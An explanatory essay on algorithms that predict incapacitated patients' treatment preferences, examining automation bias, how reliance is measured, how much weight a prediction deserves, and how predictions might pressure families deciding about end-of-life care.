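# Automation Bias and Undue Influence When Algorithms Predict an Incapacitated Patient's Wishes

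## What are treatment preference predictors, and what would count as undue influence?

A treatment preference predictor is a computer program that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose if they were able to decide. Bioethicists proposed the first one in 2007, as a statistical model built on survey answers. Newer proposals would train a language model on one person's emails, medical records and recorded conversations. Either kind of prediction would go to the relatives and clinicians making the decision, in the hope of improving on their guesses. One worry is that they may give the prediction more weight than its reliability warrants, or stop saying what they know about the patient once they have seen it.

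In an invented case, a 74-year-old man lies unconscious after a stroke, and his kidneys have failed. He will die soon without dialysis and may live for months with it, probably with severe brain damage. He left no written instructions. His daughter thinks he would want to try dialysis, but his son is unsure. The doctor shows them a screen that reads "82% likely to refuse".

The daughter and son are his surrogates, the people (usually relatives) who make medical decisions for a patient who has lost the capacity to make them. In many countries, surrogates must use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen rather than what they would prefer or think best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article on whether predictors could serve children, splits this standard into a counterfactual question (what would this patient have decided, in these circumstances,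 with capacity intact?) and a moral claim that the surrogate ought to decide accordingly. When nobody can answer the counterfactual question, surrogates decide according to the patient's best interests instead. That may not settle the dialysis case either, since doctors can reasonably disagree about whether a few more months in that condition would benefit him.

### How the predictors reach an answer

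Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, intended their patient preference predictor (PPP) for cases where neither the patient's wishes nor the patient's interests are clear. Their design starts with a representative survey of adults in a region. Each respondent answers 110 to 130 questions. Most concern the respondent's age, education, religion, health, attitudes to death and experience of intensive care. The rest describe states of incapacity and ask whether the respondent would want treatment. Each scenario specifies how impaired the person is, how burdensome the treatment would be, what condition it might leave them in, how likely that outcome is and how long it would last. A statistical model then links the respondents' characteristics to their choices.

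Their example is a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury and has a less than 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The model takes her characteristics and prognosis and returns the choice that people like her tend to make in similar circumstances. For the father on the ward, "82%" from a PPP would mean roughly that, of the surveyed people who resemble him and imagined prospects like his, 82 in 100 said no. The PPP could produce that figure without using anything he ever said or did about medical treatment.

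Critics objected to that, and in response Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed the personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They would fine-tune a large language model (a program that generates text after training on a vast amount of writing) by training it further on a small body of text by or about one person. That text could include emails, blog posts, treatment decisions in health records, transcripts of talks with doctors, and questionnaires the patient filled in while competent. Developers could give the medical material more weight by training the model on it more times. The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would choose, how the patient would want others to make the decision (for instance, how much say the family should have), and how certain and how strong those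 preferences are.

The two designs can give different predictions for the same person. Earp and colleagues describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents cannot agree on whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A PPP might indicate that most young women of her background would not want it to continue, while a P4 trained on her own writing might predict that she would.

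One of the versions they list would also use answers from surrogates and others close to the patient, collected after the patient has lost capacity. If the father's P4 already includes his son's opinion, the son learns less than he thinks when its prediction matches his own view.

A predictor could show the family a percentage, such as an 82% chance that the father would refuse dialysis, which makes clear that he might accept it. It could instead give a verdict ("He would refuse dialysis"), which hides that doubt. A language model could add a written rationale, perhaps that he would decline because he prized his independence and once wrote to a cousin about pitying a neighbour on dialysis. The daughter can ask the cousin about the letter, but the rationale may also sway her emotionally.

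The percentage on the screen differs from the program's accuracy, which is the share of people in a test group whose choices it predicts correctly. A program with 70% accuracy can show 82% for one patient and 55% for the next.

### Where the technology stands

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), a proof of concept published in NEJM AI by Georg Starke of the Technical University of Munich and colleagues, describes the first PPP built with machine learning. The researchers used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of people over 50 to predict only whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. A simple model used demographic data, a clinical model used what a hospital's electronic records would probably contain, and a personalized model used richer information about the person's preferences.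 The highest accuracy was 70.6%, averaged over five rounds in which the researchers trained a model on four-fifths of the sample and tested it on the rest. All three models predicted participants' preferences more accurately than their partners did.

The participants answered a hypothetical question about CPR, so the figure does not apply to dialysis for an unconscious man. The study also did not test what relatives do when they see such a prediction, which is the question here.

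Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, call the Munich model "P4-like", but the label fits only loosely because the model did not involve a language model fine-tuned on a person's own texts. Their own detailed prototype was still unfinished and formally untested in February 2026. Others have tried parts of the idea. Nolan, Balch and colleagues, in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, wrote scenarios for 50 simulated patients and examined whether language models could take the patients' values into account in critical care decisions. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people in four workshops to train a prototype called ACPAgent as their personal proxy for care planning. The researchers studied how participants coped with the task and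 which features they asked for.

It is unsettled whether a language model can stand in for a particular person. Earp and colleagues point to a study in which a model personalized with interview data predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* on a newer study in which "digital twins" did not yet replicate the views of the individuals they modelled.

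No hospital had put a predictor into use by October 2025, according to researchers and clinicians interviewed for *Should an AI copy of you help decide* (Belanger, 2025), a report in Ars Technica. The closest to a pilot was Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad's project at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, which was still in its conceptual phase and had enrolled no patients. Ahmad was preparing to test models on data the hospital already collects, such as injury severity, medical history and earlier treatment choices, and hoped for systems that are right about two-thirds of the time. In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Ahmad lists other sources such systems might use, including recorded conversations and data from wearable devices.

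Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, likewise found no predictor in clinical use 18 years after the first proposal. They blame the design, arguing that developers have been building elaborate imitations of advance directives (documents in which people record their treatment wishes beforehand), which give a few general preferences regardless of the care setting, the time available or the relationships among the people deciding.

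No hospital appears to have announced a deployment since, so nobody has yet observed real families using a preference predictor in routine care. The evidence on how people would respond has to come from hypothetical cases and other tasks. Other kinds of AI are arriving on the same wards, though. The National Academies' *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* (2026), a pair of webinars held in October, covered tools that identify patients who might benefit from palliative care, tools that interact with patients directly, and tools built into the clinical encounter.

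### Automation bias and what it is not

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it omits, without adequately checking other information. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on pilots' use of automated cockpit aids. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathology experts who estimated tumour cell percentages with AI help, describes it as a tendency to regard automated suggestions as infallible. That description seems stronger than necessary, because a person can know that a system makes mistakes and still fail to check it.

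The bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a faulty warning light came on. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when no light comes on for a failing engine and the pilot does not look at the other gauges.

Both errors could happen at the father's bedside. Suppose he told his daughter last spring that he would accept dialysis if he needed it. If she agrees to refuse it anyway, because she assumes the program must have accounted for such statements, she makes the first kind of error. Or suppose the doctors are proposing a two-week trial of dialysis, but the program's data come from people who were imagining lifelong dialysis. If the screen shows no warning about the mismatch and nobody in the room asks, the family makes the second kind.

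Complacency is a failure to monitor. It makes both errors more likely but is distinct from them. A hospital ethicist who checked the inputs behind the first fifty predictions, found nothing wrong and then stopped checking has become complacent, even if the next fifty predictions are all correct.

Anchoring is the influence of a first-seen figure or answer on later judgments, and it does not require any trust in machines. Rosbach and colleagues trace the idea to Tversky and Kahneman, who showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates towards it. The daughter might think the software is nonsense and still settle on a higher figure than she would have without seeing the screen. Rosbach and colleagues note that some researchers treat anchoring on machine advice as one facet of automation bias. The distinction still matters in practice, because information about the program's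 error rate might correct misplaced trust but would not obviously undo the effect of a number the daughter has already seen.

None of this makes it a mistake to follow a prediction. The son may not have spoken to his father in twenty years. If he knows that the program predicts more accurately than people in his position, and has asked what relevant information about this case it could not have had, he is justified in deferring to it. Whether someone shows automation bias depends on how adequately they checked the prediction, so agreement alone cannot establish it.

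### How researchers measure reliance

For numerical judgments the usual measure is the weight of advice. The researcher asks for an estimate, shows the advice, and asks again:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the daughter first estimates a 30% chance that her father would refuse dialysis. She then sees a prediction of about 80% and raises her estimate to 60%. She has moved 30 of the 50 points between her first estimate and the prediction, so the weight is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it entirely. If she had moved away from the prediction, to 20%, the weight would be −0.2.

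The measure has some awkward properties. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it behaves erratically when the two are close: a move from 78% to 82% after advice of 80% gives a weight of 2. Researchers often clip such values to fit between 0 and 1, which, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, can mask the true size of the effect. They also describe an alternative that always stays within that range because it uses only the sizes of the differences:

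relative reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

For the daughter who moves to 60%, this again gives 0.6. For the daughter who moves away from the prediction, to 20%, it gives 10 ÷ 70, or about 0.14. That looks like mild agreement because the formula ignores the direction of her change.

A weight of 0.6 also doesn't show by itself that she relied on the advice too much. Rosbach and colleagues report that when advice is well meant and independent of one's own view, it is generally rational to give it about half the weight, whereas people on average move only about 30% of the way. But that rule of thumb doesn't account for the conversation last spring. A weight of 0.6 may be far too much if her own estimate of 30% rested on what her father told her, but too little if it was a guess. In the latter case she would be under-relying on the advice, which means giving it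 less weight than its reliability warrants.

Many decisions are yes or no, and for these it helps to look only at cases where the person and the system initially disagree. *Adoption of correct advice* is how often the person switches to the system's answer when the system is right. *Resistance to wrong advice* is how often the person keeps their own answer when the system is wrong. Low adoption indicates under-reliance on correct advice, and low resistance indicates over-reliance on wrong advice.

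Reporting both matters because average accuracy can improve while resistance collapses. In an invented set of 100 decisions, families on their own get 60 right and the program gets 75 right. Both are right in 45 cases, only the program in 30, only the family in 15, and neither in 10. The comparison is between a bare percentage and a version that adds a persuasive written rationale, on the assumption that families change their answer only when the program disagrees with them.

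| | Family alone | Bare percentage | Percentage with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | – | 12 of 30 (40%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | – | 12 of 15 (80%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Decisions that match the patient's wish | 60 | 69 | 72 |

Overall, the rationale leads to three more correct decisions than the bare percentage, gaining nine through adoption and losing six through weaker resistance. A net gain tends to occur whenever the program is more accurate than the family, because following it then helps more often than it hurts. Almost anything that makes people more compliant will therefore raise the average. But the losses fall on patients whose relatives had understood them correctly. With the rationale, nine of those fifteen patients lose the choice they would have made, compared with three with the bare percentage.

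Studies also use different denominators, which affects how serious the problem looks. Rosbach and colleagues call it a "negative consultation" when a correct human judgment gives way to wrong advice. The rationale in the table produces nine such cases, which is 9% of all decisions but 60% of those in which the family could have been led astray. All of these yes-or-no measures also depend on knowing the right answer, which nobody can know for a patient who never regains capacity.

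### Two senses of "undue"

A prediction can have undue influence if the daughter gives it more weight than the evidence supports, so that it shifts the decision too far. Teva Brender, a hospital physician in San Francisco, told Belanger that a predictor presented as a chatbot might lead doctors and families to put "too much trust" in an algorithm. The right amount of trust depends on the predictor's accuracy and on what else the family knows.

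Influence can also be undue because of how it works, through pressure and not through evidence. Emily Moin, an intensive care physician in Pennsylvania, gave Belanger an example that has little to do with anyone's beliefs about accuracy. A doctor has 24 critically ill patients to see in a day, a relative is reluctant to sit down and talk, and everybody defaults to the model's answer as a shortcut. Ahmad has warned about tools that imitate the patient, perhaps one day in the patient's own voice, whose familiarity could blur the line between assistance and emotional manipulation. (Courts also use the phrase "undue influence", for a legal doctrine about wills and contracts. That is a separate matter.)

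Undue influence in either sense can occur without the other. The daughter might read the program's rationale alone at home, move all the way to 82% and give no further thought to what her father told her last spring. Nobody has pressed her, and her only error is giving the prediction too much weight. Or she might sit in the family meeting at 30%, hear her brother say "you're arguing with Dad now", and give way at 60%. If the evidence supports 60%, the weight of advice won't reveal the problem, because the formula gives 0.6 whether the prediction persuaded her or her brother wore her down. To detect pressure, a researcher would need another kind of observation, such as a difference between what she agrees to in the meeting and what she writes down in private.

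## How much weight does an accurate prediction deserve?

Calling a prediction's influence excessive implies that less influence would have been right. One way to find the right amount is to ask how much the prediction should influence someone who only wants to know what the patient would have chosen. That depends on how often the program is right, how often the relatives are right, and how much their mistakes overlap.

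Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, drew on 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical states of incapacity and surrogates separately guessed their answers. The surrogates were right in about 68% of 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law, and several studies found physicians less accurate than surrogates. Surrogates may be less accurate in a real hospital, where they would be grieving and struggling with the medical facts.

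### Combining a relative's answer with a program's

Suppose that, before anyone gives an opinion, a patient is as likely to accept a treatment as to refuse it. A relative who is right 68% of the time thinks the patient would refuse. A program that is right 70.6% of the time, the best result from the Munich study of CPR preferences, predicts that the patient would accept. Suppose too that each is equally accurate for patients who would accept and patients who would refuse, and that their errors are independent.

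If the patient would in fact accept, the program is right (a chance of 0.706) and the relative is wrong (0.32). If the patient would refuse, the program is wrong (0.294) and the relative is right (0.68). Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the odds that the patient would accept:

(0.706 × 0.32) ÷ (0.294 × 0.68) = 2.40 ÷ 2.125 = 1.13

The program's ratio of right answers to wrong ones is 2.40, and the relative's is 2.125. When they disagree, dividing the first ratio by the second gives odds of 1.13 to 1 that the program is right, or a probability of 53%, which is close to a coin toss. At 81.7%, the accuracy reported for one prototype, the program's ratio would be 4.46 and the probability about 68%. When the relative and the 70.6% program agree, multiplying their ratios gives odds of 5.1 to 1, or about an 84% chance that they are right.

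The two accuracy figures come from different people answering different questions, so the result is only an illustration. Still, a relative who is 68% sure that the patient would refuse should be only 47% sure after a modestly accurate program predicts the opposite. The relative should take the prediction into account without treating it as settled.

The even starting odds matter too. Shalowitz and colleagues also built a crude predictor that used no personal information. It predicted that people would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would not want it otherwise. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same scenarios, which were probably easier than average to predict.

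That rule can be accurate without adding anything to what a family already knows about people in general. In a national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Because the rule gives the same answer for everyone in such a coma, a family that starts from that figure should stay at 75% after seeing the prediction. A family that treated the rule's 75% accuracy as new evidence would wrongly multiply the starting odds of 3 to 1 by 3 again and reach 9 to 1, or 90%. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the family also knows how often the most common answer would have been right.

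### When two opinions are partly one

Relatives and programs can also make the same mistake for the same reason. Rid and Wendler point out that surrogates would supply much of the information a predictor needs, and might project their own religious attitudes onto the patient. If a daughter overstates how devout her father was, her own guess and the program's prediction may both be wrong. A P4 trained on relatives' answers would be exposed to their errors more directly.

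Shared errors mainly reduce the reassurance a family can take when the relative and the program agree. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, with the earlier accuracies of 68% for the relative and 70.6% for the program, both would be wrong about 94 times if their errors were independent. If shared errors raised that to 200, the relative alone would be wrong 120 times, the program alone 94 times, and both would be right 586 times. When they agreed, they would be right 75% of the time (586 of 786), down from 84% with independent errors. When they disagreed, the program would be right 56% of the time, up from 53%.

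The same thing happens if the relative sees the prediction before giving an opinion. Suppose a program that is 70.6% accurate predicts that the father would refuse, and the daughter goes along with it in half the cases where she would otherwise have disagreed. Among patients who would refuse, she now agrees 84% of the time (68% plus half of 32%). Among patients who would accept, she agrees 66% of the time (32% plus half of 68%). She is therefore only 1.27 times (84 ÷ 66) as likely to agree when the prediction is right as when it is wrong, compared with 2.125 times (68 ÷ 32) if she hadn't seen it.

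Her agreement, combined with the program's 2.40, gives a 75% chance that he would refuse. A doctor who treated her agreement as an independent opinion would count part of the program's evidence twice and get 84%. If she always agreed with the program, her agreement would add nothing and the chance would stay at 70.6%.

Her disagreement, however, is as strong evidence as it was before she saw the prediction, assuming that she gives way equally often when she is right and when she is wrong. She still disagrees with the prediction for 34% of the patients who would accept and 16% of those who would refuse, and 34 ÷ 16 is again 2.125. On the same assumption, her agreement is weak evidence once she has seen the prediction, which is one argument for asking the family before showing it to them.

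### From the average patient to this one

If a program gives a reliable probability for the individual patient, that is the figure to use, rather than the program's average accuracy. Suppose the program shows an 82% chance that a father would refuse dialysis, and its developers have checked that about 82 in 100 patients given that figure do refuse. If his daughter, with the usual 68% accuracy, thinks he would accept, the combined chance of refusal is 68%. If the program had shown 55%, the combined chance would be 37%. The program's prediction should therefore outweigh her opinion in the first case but not in the second.

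*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* gives a reason to expect such variation. The study tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, generated from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. Each patient faced 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 predicted about 70% of the choices correctly and did better when the options differed more sharply. Earp and colleagues note that a patient's preferences matter most when no option is medically superior. If patients also see less difference between the options in those cases, a program's average accuracy across all choices will overstate its accuracy where families most need it.

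The displayed percentage can also be wrong when a patient's case doesn't fit the program's categories well. Rid and Wendler expect their survey to cover only 10 to 20 scenarios, and concede that clinicians may be unsure whether a patient's impairment counts as moderate or severe.

Unusual patients are a harder problem. The crude rule is wrong for every person who would want to be kept alive in a hopeless coma. Earp and colleagues argue that a P4 would avoid this weakness because it learns from the individual, whereas a PPP works only for people whose preferences are close enough to their group's average. Research on "digital twins" of individuals gives grounds for doubt. In one experiment on choices between options in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins predicted fewer than 60% of individual choices correctly. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026)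 cautions that a model can match a population's overall pattern without matching the individuals in it. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues say in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that it is unclear whether language models can capture how individuals differ in their treatment choices.

Someone who knows that their father was unusual has reason to discount the prediction only if the difference bears on this choice and the program missed it. Many children believe their father was one of a kind, so that belief alone is a weak reason. They would have a stronger one if he had belonged to a small religious community that regards prolonging life as a duty and the program had recorded only "Christian".

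A remembered conversation may count for even more. Marchegiani (2026) argues that a P4 is unnecessary where there is direct evidence of the individual's preference. The father told his daughter last spring that he would accept dialysis if he needed it. If a man who would accept dialysis in his present condition is nine times as likely to have said that as a man who would refuse, the daughter should move from even odds to a 10% chance of refusal. The 82% on the screen should then raise that chance only to 34%.

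Nine may be far too high, though. If he was picturing himself in a clinic chair with a newspaper, his remark is weak evidence of what he would want if dialysis meant being kept alive while unconscious, with severe brain damage the likely result. Shalowitz and colleagues found that explicitly discussing treatment preferences had not made surrogates more accurate. Some conversations surely help, but having talked about it isn't enough. The daughter needs to ask how closely his words fit what is happening now.

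### When a mistake cannot be undone

Even when a predicted probability is correct, the family still has to decide how sure they should be before acting on it. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus*, which covers predicting recovery after prolonged seizures, required strong evidence that a predictor was accurate before recommending it for counselling families. Its panel agreed that most patients and surrogates would find a mistaken prediction of a poor outcome, if it led to the death of someone who could have recovered reasonably well, far worse than a long period of uncertainty. A mistaken prediction that a patient would refuse treatment can cause a death in the same way.

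The required probability follows from how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose that wrongly withholding dialysis is *k* times as bad as wrongly giving it, and let *p* be the probability that the father would refuse. Withholding it does less expected harm only when

*p* > *k* ÷ (*k* + 1)

If the two errors are equally bad, the family needs to be more than 50% sure that the father would refuse dialysis before withholding it. If wrongly withholding treatment is four times as bad as wrongly giving it, they need to be more than 80% sure, and if it is nine times as bad, more than 90%. When the daughter has only her general impression to go on, the combined figure for the father is 68%, so withholding dialysis makes sense only if *k*, the ratio of the first harm to the second, is below about 2.1.

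Under substituted judgment, *k* should reflect the father's values too. Shalowitz and colleagues cite research finding that most Americans see being permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate as equal to death or worse. A man who dreaded that condition might consider unwanted treatment the more serious mistake.

The doctors propose a two-week trial of dialysis, which they can stop and during which they may learn more about his prognosis. The daughter could therefore believe that her father would probably refuse dialysis and still agree to the trial. Someone who saw only her decision might conclude that she had ignored the prediction, when she had given it full weight and then considered how bad each possible mistake would be.

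### Should the more accurate party decide?

Hubbard and Greenblum (2020), in *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a sufficiently good algorithm should replace the family as decision-maker. Their "autonomy algorithm", a name they take from an earlier proposal, would mine health records, medical research and social media to predict what a patient would choose. It would have sole authority to decide for adults who once had capacity, who left no relevant advance directive and no medical power of attorney (a document appointing someone to decide for them), and whose data revealed enough about their values. Patients could opt out beforehand.

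Hubbard and Greenblum say relatives get to decide mainly because they presumably know the patient best and presumably want to act on the patient's preferences. Hubbard and Greenblum think an algorithm would do better on both counts. Surrogates predict no better than someone who always guesses the most common preference. They often misunderstand the patient's condition, many suffer from anxiety or depression, and they have trouble separating their own preferences from the patient's. The argument is that if the reasons for trusting relatives are better reasons for trusting the algorithm, the family should defer to it.

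Their evidence that an algorithm would know the patient better is indirect. In one study they cite, a program needed 70 Facebook "likes" to judge someone's personality better than a friend did, 150 to do better than a family member and 300 to do better than a spouse. Another study linked personality to end-of-life preferences among men with prostate cancer. Neither tested whether likes predict treatment choices, and each step from likes to personality to treatment probably loses some accuracy. Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, doubt that even the best data would predict such choices accurately. The general idea that formulas can beat people has better support. Rid and Wendler cite research across many fields in which statistical predictions beat expert judgment about 60% of the time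 and equalled it the rest of the time.

If all that matters is matching the patient's choice, even a small advantage in accuracy justifies deferring to the program. Suppose the program is right 70.6% of the time, the human decision-maker is right 68% of the time, and their errors are independent. Following the program in every disagreement would then give 26 more patients in every 1,000 the treatment they would have chosen, even though the program would be right in only slightly more than half of the disagreements. If each side offers only a yes or a no, no other policy would match more patients' choices.

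But relatives can usually offer more than a yes or no. They may be very sure or barely sure, and the daughter may remember what her father said last spring. A rule that always favours the algorithm ignores this information. Hubbard and Greenblum partly concede the point in a footnote, saying that families who disagree with the algorithm would need to provide evidence for their view. If that evidence can change the outcome, the algorithm no longer has sole authority, and its answer stands only until the family shows otherwise. This position is more defensible, but it leaves the burden of proof on the daughter.

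They also consider the objection that overriding relatives would damage something valuable in family life. They reply that if this justified setting aside the algorithm, it would also justify overriding a competent patient's choice, which is absurd. But when a competent man refuses dialysis, doctors must respect his choice because the decision is his. A 70.6% chance that he would have refused is a prediction about a decision he never made, and relatives who go against it may still be doing what he wanted.

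Hubbard and Greenblum want clinical trials, independent audits for bias, and a gradual handover in which the algorithm first contributes to decisions that families and clinicians make together.

### Evidence of a preference and authority to decide

The researchers who proposed these predictors mostly want them to inform decisions that people still make. Rid and Wendler would give the prediction to surrogates and clinicians, who would still make the decision. Earp and colleagues would, at least initially, let surrogates with legal authority decide what role a P4 plays, and would ask patients in advance how much weight it should have compared with their relatives. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of the P4 proposal, told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that surrogates and doctors can give the predictions "some weight" without following them blindly.

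Even under substituted judgment, a prediction is evidence only on what *Paediatric Preference Prediction* calls the counterfactual question of what the patient would choose if able. However accurate it is, it cannot establish the separate moral claim that the surrogate ought to decide accordingly. An accurate tool might still come to bind clinicians in practice, but only through pressure or hospital policy.

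Some surrogates reject the moral claim. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Five said they would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. For such a surrogate, even a perfect prediction may not settle the decision, but it is still relevant. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of arguments on both sides, treats the patient's preferences as central to best interests too. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictors to improve best-interests decisions. The daughter could weigh an 82% chance of refusal against her father's likely pain and his prospects, and conclude that a trial of dialysis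 would still be better for him.

A patient may also want relatives to decide even if they are less accurate. The father may have trusted his children to do right by him, or thought they would cope better if they made the decision. Giving it to a program would then go against something he wanted. This wish seems less common than it first appears. Earp and colleagues report that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first when told that surrogates often do not know the patient's preferences. For most people, then, wanting relatives to decide may depend on believing that they know what the patient would choose.

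None of this weakens the prediction as evidence. The son and daughter may have the right to make the decision and still be wrong to disregard the prediction. How much each should revise their view depends on what they already know. The table assumes that the 82% is reliable for patients like their father and independent of the relative's own evidence. The last column gives the weight of advice that would be correct in each case.

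| What the relative knows | Own estimate of refusal | Estimate after seeing 82% | Correct weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son: nothing relevant | 50% | 82% | 1.00 |
| Daughter: a general impression, right 68% of the time | 32% | 68% | 0.72 |
| Daughter: a remark nine times likelier from a man who would accept | 10% | 34% | 0.33 |

People usually shift about 30% of the way towards advice. That would be nearly right for the daughter if her father's remark is as informative as the last row assumes. The same shift would move the son from 50% to about 60%, which would give far too little weight to the only real evidence he has.

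## How could a prediction put pressure on the people at a family meeting?

The son and daughter in the stroke case would probably discuss the 82% figure in a meeting with the doctor rather than each weigh it in private. In that meeting, the figure may change what people are willing to say as well as what they believe. No predictor is in use yet, so bioethicists and clinicians have had to reason about how such a meeting would go. Some of their claims are predictions about behaviour that a study could refute, while others are moral claims that don't depend on how people behave.

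### A direct answer to a painful question

Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues argue from the hypothetical case of Ms. P, who is in intensive care with sepsis and respiratory failure. She has been on a ventilator for almost a week, her brain is damaged and her kidneys are about to fail. Her children must decide about dialysis, and may soon have to decide about a feeding tube and a tracheostomy (an opening in the neck for a breathing tube). They do not believe dialysis would benefit her, but an algorithm suggests giving it. They cannot see how her Facebook posts from three years ago apply to her current condition. They may also have watched her quality of life decline since then, and they know she liked to appear happy to her friends.

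Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues expect the algorithm's answer to attract families and clinicians because it is direct and quantitative while the choice is so hard. Surrogates have good reason to want relief. David Wendler, who helped design the PPP, said on a 2024 episode of the geriatrics and palliative care podcast GeriPal that, according to some data, a quarter to a third of surrogates have symptoms of post-traumatic stress afterwards. One surrogate remembered a doctor coming in and asking whether they wanted to kill their dad that day. On the same episode, Jenny Blumenthal-Barby predicted that the algorithm's answer would become a default that surrogates and clinicians would find very hard to override. Her prediction is plausible, but she cited no data from family meetings.

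Her editorial also argues that a clinical team might feel bound to treat the prediction as decisive, because courts have ranked substituted judgment above best interests whenever someone can supply it. If the predictor worked as well as its proponents hope, surrogates and clinicians might even be morally or legally obliged to follow it. Ms. P's children could then no longer decide based on what they think is best for her.

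That ranking applies only if someone has good enough grounds for saying what the patient would have chosen. Wendler's example on the podcast was a person who had firmly rejected blood transfusions all their life. He thinks respect for that person outweighs any view of their best interests, but that surrogates should shift towards best interests when they are less confident about the patient's wishes. A predictor makes this rule harder to apply because it can return an answer for almost anyone. A doctor who might otherwise have said that nobody knew what Ms. P would want could see "55% likely to accept" on the screen and treat her wishes as known, although 55% is barely better than not knowing.

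A doctor who replies to the children, "But she would have wanted it," does not answer either of their objections. They think the posts are out of date, which is a reason to give the prediction less weight. They also think dialysis would not help her, which is a claim about the treatment rather than her wishes.

The P4's proponents would accept the first doubt more readily than the second. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* that a decision informed by values the patient held while competent respects her autonomy more than one based solely on other people's view of her interests. If they are right, Ms. P's children might wrong her by setting aside a wish for dialysis because they considered the treatment pointless. But a predicted choice may not reflect her values. Earp and colleagues (2026) say a P4 should look for the treatment that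 fits a patient's deeper values, even where the patient would have chosen differently out of fear, as with someone who refused intravenous drugs because of a morbid fear of needles. Ms. P's children could reasonably ask whether the algorithm had predicted the choice she would make or the treatment that fits her values.

### How much must a relative prove?

In a 2024 commentary, Rahimzadeh argues that surrogates may struggle to defend their own view against a contrary prediction because they feel they have a greater burden of proof. Earp and colleagues reply that the burden already exists because clinicians and families often disagree today, and each side has to offer reasonable evidence.

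A prediction can make the family's burden heavier. If a daughter says her father would accept dialysis, a doctor who never met him before his stroke has little basis for disagreeing. But if the screen shows an 82% chance that he would refuse, she has to make a case against the prediction.

Some of that extra burden is fair. If the 82% is reliable, the odds that he would refuse are about 4.6 to 1. To bring those odds back to even, she needs evidence about 4.6 times as likely to come from a man who would accept as from a man who would refuse. Her general impression, with a factor of about 2.1, is too weak, but his remark last spring would be enough if the factor of nine is right.

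Even odds may be the wrong target, though. Suppose the family considers wrongly withholding treatment four times as bad as wrongly giving it, and so wants to be at least 80% sure that he would refuse dialysis. The prediction only just meets that threshold, and evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 1.14 would bring it back below. Her general impression is then more than enough. A doctor who asks her "can you show that he would have wanted it?" is demanding far more than the decision requires. It would be fairer to ask whether, given everything she knows, the family is still sure enough to let him die without dialysis.

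A relative may find it hard to put what she knows about the patient into words. Wendler pointed out on GeriPal that people often admire a relative who says "I just know him" and cannot explain why, yet distrust an AI system that cannot explain itself. He wondered whether this was a double standard. In a meeting, though, the prediction might be more persuasive than the relative, because everyone can read a percentage, while "I just know him" may sound like a refusal to answer. A researcher could test this by giving clinicians the same statement from a relative, with and without a contrary prediction, and asking how convincing they find the statement.

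### Who decides when to use the tool?

Cordeiro and Kirjanenko, in *Keeping the humans in the loop*, describe Stephan, a middle-aged immigrant with sepsis from a diabetic foot ulcer. He is too confused to decide about an amputation, so his doctor, Marta, considers using a P4 built from his emails and online posts. Seventeen years ago, soon after his diagnosis, he wrote online that he would rather be dead than blind or immobile. Five years ago he stopped communicating online. He came to rely on his support worker, Emily, to confide in and to keep him informed about advances in prosthetics and vision treatment. Two years ago his first grandchild was born, which gave him a new sense of purpose.

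According to Earp and colleagues, Cordeiro and Kirjanenko argue that relying on a P4 while excluding the people close to a patient could make clinicians more paternalistic. They want family, close friends and support workers in the conversation. The P4's proponents also want relatives involved. But Stephan's relatives and Emily could attend the meeting and still have little influence. If Marta trusts the model over them, she will be deciding for Stephan as he was when he wrote those posts, even though they are the ones who know how he has changed since.

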